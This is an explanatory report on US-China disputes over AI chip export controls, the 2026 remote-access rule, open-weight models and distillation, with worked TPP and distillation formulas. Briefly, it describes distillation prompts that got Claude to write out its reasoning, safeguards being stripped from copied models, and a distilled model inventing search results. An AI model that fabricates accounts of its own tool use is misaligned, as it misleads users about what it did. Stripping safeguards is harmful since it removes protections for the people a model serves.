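# Chip export controls, open-weight models and unauthorised distillation in US-China bargaining over AI

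## Chips, models and copying: what the two governments dispute

The United States and China disagree about three parts of the artificial intelligence (AI) business. The US government restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips. It also accuses Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American models without permission. Chinese companies now produce some of the most capable models that anyone can download for free, which worries Americans for both security and trade reasons. Chinese officials describe the chip restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back, and they defend distillation and free publication as ordinary practice. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but the dispute over chips and copying continues.

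### Making and running a large model

A large language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and predicts the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and they hold what it has learned. Z.AI, a Beijing developer, designed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

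Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment in an enormous body of text and code, and after every batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason. The computation required grows with the size of the model and the amount of text, so a large pretraining run occupies thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months.

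Post-training comes afterwards and is usually shorter. Developers train the model on examples of what they want (a solved equation, a repaired program, a polite refusal), or they let it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This stage adds many of the model's safeguards against misuse and much of its skill at particular jobs.

Human experts can write the worked examples used in training, but they are slow and expensive. In distillation, a developer instead puts the questions to a stronger model (the teacher), which may belong to another company, and trains its own model (the student) on the replies. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a former Alibaba engineer explained that an American model answers a hard question once, and the Chinese team keeps the answer and builds its own system around it. According to the same article, distillation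 cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing power.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says that measures against distillation will probably first affect the intermediate releases that developers make by post-training an existing model, while limits on rented computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. This division is rough, because reinforcement learning on hard problems also takes a great deal of computing power.

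Developers still need chips after training a model, because every question a user asks has to be run through the model's weights. A developer with millions of users needs enough data centres to handle their questions. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many people a Chinese company can serve as well as how large a model it can train.

### Who holds the chips and who holds the weights

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips at the centre of the dispute, and its American competitor AMD sells comparable ones. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Ascend processors. Triolo thinks the Chinese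 chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training.

Apart from smuggling, a Chinese company can get access to American chips by buying them or by renting time on chips in someone else's data centre (remote access). To sell it a controlled chip, the seller needs an export licence, which is the US government's permission to send a listed item to a given country or buyer. Officials review licence applications either under a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal, or case by case, on the merits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, now uses case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since November 2026 BIS has also required licences for chips going to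 data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

US companies need a licence from BIS to ship goods, software or technology to an organisation on its Entity List, and BIS will probably refuse one, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

Control of a model depends on who holds its weights. OpenAI (which makes GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, so these are called closed models. Customers use them through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. The company can monitor requests, refuse some and close accounts. It also sets terms of use. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic does not allow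 this without permission.

A developer loses control of an open-weight model on release and cannot recall it. Anyone with enough chips can run it, inspect it, train it further and try to strip out its safeguards. Chinese officials usually call such models "open source", though developers often keep the training data and code private. Six Chinese developers matter most here: DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot with Kimi, Z.AI (or Zhipu) with GLM, MiniMax and StepFun. All six have published weights. They also appear in a September 2026 advisory in which US security agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

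### Complaints and aims

The formal reason American officials give for withholding chips is national security. When BIS issued its November rule, the Commerce Department said it wanted other countries to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" so long as nobody exploited sensitive technology against the United States, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. President Donald Trump talks more about staying ahead of China. "We're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way," he told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also supports selling chips below the most advanced grade, which he called "a good thing, not a bad thing".

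Estimates of the US lead in AI vary. Trump put it at a year or more. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* cites lower estimates: David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, put the lead at three to six months in 2025, and the Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro model about eight months behind in 2026. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said in August that China was already winning in open-weight models.

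Chinese officials reject the security argument and see the controls mainly as a way to preserve the American lead. After the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the US of overstretching the idea of national security and called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction here means applying American law to dealings between Chinese companies and, for example, a data centre in Malaysia. The Ministry of Commerce said the controls destabilise the global chip supply chain and asked the US to return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Chinese leaders want relief from the controls and an industry that no longer needs that relief. Foreign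 Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's AI progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported.

American officials describe unauthorised distillation as theft. Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and technology, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He also argued that copiers can release products that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Treasury Secretary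 Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft". His wording suggests that some distillation may be permitted, though he did not say where that line is.

China's Ministry of Commerce calls the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its spokesperson said that distillation is "a neutral technical means" used by companies everywhere, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry therefore sees an American double standard, motivated by a wish to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also objects to security agencies taking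 sides in what it regards as a commercial matter.

The charge of a double standard is fair about the technique but weaker about permission, because a developer that publishes its weights invites others to use them within the terms of any licence it attaches, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation of their models. But breaking a company's terms is primarily a contractual matter, and distillation itself is not illegal. The two governments may be closer on this than their statements suggest. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators said in a private meeting that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing concrete.

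The American position on open-weight models is less clear. Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have won users in the US who find them cheaper, but no one can switch off a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of October the US had not banned these models outright or put their makers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou instead found a mixture of technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases and efforts to strengthen American open-weight models. The aim appears to be to keep Chinese models out of sensitive places and give customers an alternative.

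The Chinese government takes pride in open models, and its Ministry of Commerce stresses that companies everywhere, including American ones, may use them. A commentary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the whole campaign against distillation as a sign of "deeper U.S. unease" about Chinese AI, "especially its open-source models", though this is a guess at motive. Open models and distillation are connected in practice, because when a developer distils a closed model and publishes the student model's weights, whatever the student model learned becomes available to everyone.

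### Who decides

The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, is responsible for the export rules through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). However, BIS said that Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote and directed the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same week, Trump acknowledged friction between Treasury and Commerce. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on one Nvidia customer to avoid a "blow up" with China, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported.

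The administration has been similarly cautious with the Entity List. An interagency committee approves additions, but the Commerce Department has to publish them. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the department was holding back more than 100 approved names, including DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with China. The administration will therefore not necessarily restrict a company just because it has the legal power to do so.

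Treasury can impose sanctions, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, also negotiates with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. President Trump settles the largest questions himself. In December 2025 he announced that China could buy the H200, and BIS wrote the corresponding rule the following month (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

Congress can limit the administration's options by law. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Democrats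 won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the result makes it harder for Trump to deliver what he has promised Xi Jinping.

Decision-making in Beijing is more opaque. The Ministry of Commerce is responsible for trade and threatens countermeasures over both chips and distillation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has a central part in enforcing rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry's development. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked this ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their output begins. Answering is awkward for the government because it supports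 distillation for industrial uses, in a policy package that eight agencies published in January. Chinese government documents do not, however, tell companies to distil American models.

### One negotiation or several

Negotiators call it issue linkage when agreement on one question depends on agreement on another. The two governments already practise it in trade. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding under which the US held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. In the same article, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else, except perhaps Taiwan.

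Safety is harder to include in such a trade. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* reports that American participants in official contacts tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while Chinese participants tend to worry about the stability of their political system and self-reliance in hardware. Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat, says AI is one of the hardest subjects to discuss because of the "fear of chokepoints, being held back". But Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, sensed "shared vulnerability" at unofficial meetings in China over the summer.

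The two governments face a common danger from AI, which gives them a reason to discuss safety whatever happens with chip controls. But each can also withhold cooperation on safety. Chinese negotiators may not want to offer safety assurances while the controls stand, and American negotiators may not want to give up chips that narrow the US lead in exchange for those assurances. The governments could settle chips, copying and open models together with safety, deal with safety separately, or settle none of these issues.

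## How the US chip restrictions work

The American restrictions apply to hardware. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a company needs a licence to send China a sufficiently powerful chip or a server that contains one. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so a rule about goods leaving American ports would not cover them. BIS therefore also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or machinery, under the foreign direct product rule. Such a chip stays under US rules after someone builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026). The rule thus allows BIS to regulate data centres in Malaysia.

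### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number it works on. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so raw speed would overstate the performance of a chip working at low precision. Multiplying by the bit length roughly corrects for this. In the rule text that GOMSA (2026) reprints, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS ignores the "sparse" speeds that manufacturers advertise, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

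Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824.

If BIS limited only TPP, a manufacturer could avoid the limit by dividing one large chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and wiring them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Only silicon with advanced transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding older circuitry.

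The Bureau of Industry and Security set the current limits in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Category in the regulations | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
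| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

### Chips designed around the limits

BIS issued its first controls of this kind on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included link speed because training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links, so Chinese companies could buy them legally. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed condition and introduced performance density, which brought both chips under the licence requirement.

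Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (the limit is 2,400) and a performance density of about 2.9 (the limit is 3.2). But it has more and faster memory than the H100. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 was therefore quite good for running large models, though poor for training them.

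Other rules target China's ability to make its own chips. The October 2022 package restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and BIS revised those restrictions a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), described the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Huawei can design a processor without American permission, but making it in quantity requires a factory with the right machines and a supply of this memory.

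A Chinese designer might also order chips from a foreign factory under another company's name. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) tightened the checks that chip factories must make. Factories now have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

The outgoing Biden administration published a much broader measure in the same month, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies could have shipped chips without a licence to 18 allies and partners, and in limited amounts to every country not under an arms embargo. The Trump administration announced in May 2025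 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales. The administration reversed this decision in July. The following month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the sales it permitted in China.

The H200 was a larger concession. It calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, and it has more memory than either. Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025 covered only sales to approved Chinese customers, and the rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The rule gives examples of the chips it covers and also sets performance limits, which Compute Law Blog lists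 as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far outside these limits.

BIS attached several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The seller must show that exports will not divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes that cap as a share of total TPP, so weak chips count for less than powerful ones. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including China. The military and weapons programmes that US rules already exclude remain excluded.

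An independent laboratory in the United States must also test every shipment before export. This requirement is meant to raise revenue as well as check the chips, because chips arriving from Taiwan for testing incur a 25% import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and charging the tariff on arrival avoids at least the most direct conflict with that ban. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation, imposes the tariff under a 1962 law about imports that threaten national security, even though the US government then licenses the chips for export to China.

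### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a country where the seller needs no licence, or conceal the final customer, and then send the servers on to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 advanced AI chips had reached China this way during 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate supports the claim that smuggling matters, but the range is too wide to show much about how far smuggling offsets the controls.

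A Chinese developer can rent chips that stay outside China, so no secret shipment is needed. It sends its data and code over the internet to, say, a Malaysian data centre and receives the trained model back. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) observes that the older rules restricted direct sales but arguably did not prevent this kind of access.

Chinese companies could also try to buy chips for their own overseas subsidiaries. BIS had addressed this in November 2023 by requiring exporters to get a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this headquarters test to another part of the regulations, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026). When the administration stopped enforcing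 the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether the test still applied.

The uncertainty lasted a year. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for these buyers, but it let legitimate data centres continue using the chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped in the meantime. The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent from others is even harder to estimate, because the contracts are private and no goods cross a border. It appears large enough to matter to at least one leading developer, since VOA reported that Moonshot's releases would slow without it.

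It can be difficult to tell from outside whether a company owns chips or rents them. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and had grown out of a Chinese gaming business, was helping Chinese companies evade the controls. Megaspeed said that it complied with the law. In such cases, an exporter has to find out who owns the data centre and who uses its chips, and the November 2026 rule requires exporters to ask about both.

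### What the remote-access rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS accepts comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that someone who can train or run advanced models on rented chips can use those models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation, just as if they owned the chips.

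The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to certain companies. Those are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the chips involved. For the H100, the calculation is:

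12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre could therefore rent up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the limit, or about 333 B200s.

WilmerHale, a law firm, calls the threshold "notably low" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its allowance for low-volume orders. The threshold is also low for model training. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. But the limit applies to the computing power available at one time, not the total used over a project. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 chips could in principle complete in about five months, though a larger flagship model would take far longer.

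AnJie Broad, a Chinese law firm, argues in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an article on the rule's scope, that the text is unclear about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of three Chinese companies, no company exceeds the limit on its own, but together they use nearly twice the permitted amount. WilmerHale's description of the rule suggests that the limit applies to the combined total. Dividing the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system.

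The rules look through a subsidiary to its parent company, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. According to AnJie Broad, a company does not count as Chinese merely because its founder or some of its staff are Chinese. However, exporters must also find out whether the data centre's customers are under the direct or indirect "ownership or control" of people in the listed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive reading of "parent company", and it makes it harder to judge how the rules apply to a Chinese-founded start-up in Singapore.

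The rule also covers access through an intermediary, such as a Japanese company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that supplying a model to a Chinese company can also trigger the rule, so a data centre has to know something about its customers' customers.

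An exporter cannot protect itself by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. The obligation also applies to anyone who holds the chips later. For example, a Malaysian operator that bought its servers for local banks and then rents them to a Chinese developer must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing them. According to WilmerHale, American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule.

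The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or videos. BIS does not think these pose the same security threat. The operator's access must be exclusively for that purpose, so a company could not use the exemption for a cluster of chips that also trains a chatbot. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and a system that generates new content does not qualify.

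The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or how many there are. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are too likely to reach prohibited users. US exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports the products, quantities and parties to BIS each month. So an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it still needs a licence if it then rents too much computing power to Chinese customers.

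BIS says it may add countries to the list. It also threatens penalties, including import restrictions, against governments that tolerate evasion. BIS is partly using the rule to demand that Malaysia and Thailand police a trade that their own laws may allow.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. VOA reports that BIS confirmed the date in guidance on 1 December and said it would consider requests case by case. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect got a shorter grace period and could travel under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

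Case-by-case review gives the administration considerable discretion. BIS can approve most of these applications or very few without rewriting the rule, and it can attach conditions to licences.

The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, removing its country tiers and its control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. That control had never applied to published weights. The new rule keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and much of the new data-centre control would not work without it.

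### Whether BIS can regulate a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Someone who rents a chip remotely does not receive the chip itself, and BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly given it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes this history as evidence that BIS thought it needed a change in the statute. That is reasonable, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

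BIS answers that it is regulating the hardware. This is fairly convincing for new shipments, since BIS has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. For chips already abroad, it treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)". The regulations already define such transfers to include a change of end use within a country, even if the term sounds strained when the chips stay in the same rack.

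The argument is weakest for a data centre that was renting to Chinese companies before 19 November and continues to do so, because the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in this case. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions". This may still be effective, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

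BIS also maintains that an older provision, section 744.23, already required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". If BIS is right, some operators were violating the rules well before November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

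A court may not resolve any of this soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on challenging federal regulations, so an opponent would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Data-centre operators have the best grounds to sue, but they may be reluctant to because most of them will need BIS's approval for their next order of chips.

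## How distillation passes ability from one model to another

The chip rules do not cover a model's answers, so a developer can distil an American model without importing or renting the chips behind it. How much the developer gains depends on what it can see of the American model's output, which questions it asks and how good its own model already is.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation started as a way to make models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted small networks that could serve many users cheaply and perform almost as well as large ones. They trained the small network to reproduce both the correct answers and the large network's probabilities.

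A network that recognises handwritten digits gives each digit a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For one picture of a 2, it might give the digit 3 a probability of one in a million and the digit 7 one in a billion. These numbers reveal that this particular 2 looks a bit like a 3, which the label "2" does not. But they are so small that they would barely affect the student's training. Hinton and his colleagues therefore softened the probabilities with a "temperature", T:

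p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's score for answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the teacher scores a picture 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7", the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5 they become 68%, 21% and 11%, so the student gets a much clearer signal about the wrong answers.

The student's training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets:

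L = α × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − α) × H(y, q₁)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which is smallest when q equals p. In the first part, p is the teacher's softened probabilities and q is the student's, both at temperature T. The second part compares the correct answer, y, with the student's probabilities at the normal temperature of 1. The weight α balances the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when the correct answers counted for considerably less than the teacher's probabilities. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the first part in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates.

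"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports a test of the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training pictures. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when looking at other digits.

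A language model does the same kind of classification each time it writes a token (a fragment of text), choosing from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or more. A student model trained to match its teacher's probabilities at every position can gain abilities that the training text does not demonstrate. For example, *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes students that trained only on short documents but can handle long ones because their teachers could.

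The method requires the teacher's probabilities, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model can also compute them easily, but its customers usually cannot.

### Learning from text alone

An API usually returns only text, or text with the probabilities of a few leading alternatives. The customer sees that the teacher wrote "therefore" but not that "so" was almost as likely. The loss then becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning:

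L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the question and the earlier part of the answer. Training raises this probability. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for this method than distillation, since the student never sees the teacher's probability distribution, which Hinton's method uses. Each answer carries less information without the distribution, but the method works with any teacher that outputs text.

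A developer collects prompts, such as competition problems or broken programs. It sends them to the teacher model, stores the replies, removes the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Filtering is easy in mathematics and programming because software can compare an answer with the known solution or run the program. Other subjects require a person or another model to judge the answers. In a 2025 paper that The Straits Times describes, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the replies, and trained smaller Qwen models on them.

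A student model learns little about solving new problems from answers alone, so developers prefer reasoning traces, in which the teacher model works through a problem and corrects its mistakes. OpenAI hid the full traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users only a summary. Distillers can still ask a model to write out its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. This reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer, but it can still be good training material.

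The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student generates several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and the training software reinforces the better ones, so the student can learn without copying the teacher's text. This is reinforcement learning with the teacher supplying the reward, and it is useful for tasks where software cannot check the answer.

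A third variant, on-policy distillation, gives the student feedback on every token of its own attempts. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, use this measure:

feedback on token t = log(teacher's probability of t) − log(student's probability of t)

If the student gave a token it wrote a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the feedback is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the feedback is −1.1 and training makes the token less likely. This helps because the student practises on the kinds of mistakes it actually makes. But the calculation needs the teacher's probabilities, so a developer working with a closed model generally has to use written corrections or scores instead.

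The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that developers can use distillation at several stages of training, including pretraining. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), anyone with API access can replicate "a substantial fraction" of a leading model's capability for far less than the original training cost. Two published examples suggest roughly how large that fraction is.

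### Shanghai Jiao Tong University and o1

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) described how a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had distilled it. The team selected about 5,000 solutions to mathematical problems in which o1 reflected on its own work, and used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese. This produced 10,750 examples in English and Chinese. The team then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these examples and tested it before and after, mostly on subjects other than mathematics.

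| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions from the LIMA set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Planning questions from the Auto-J set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Resisting false premises (Chinese) | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions (English) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| General factual questions (Chinese) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |

The student model became better at organising long answers but gained no factual knowledge. Its answers sometimes included invented search results, as if it had used a search engine. Three experts measured the gains in planning by marking answers to only 100 questions, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

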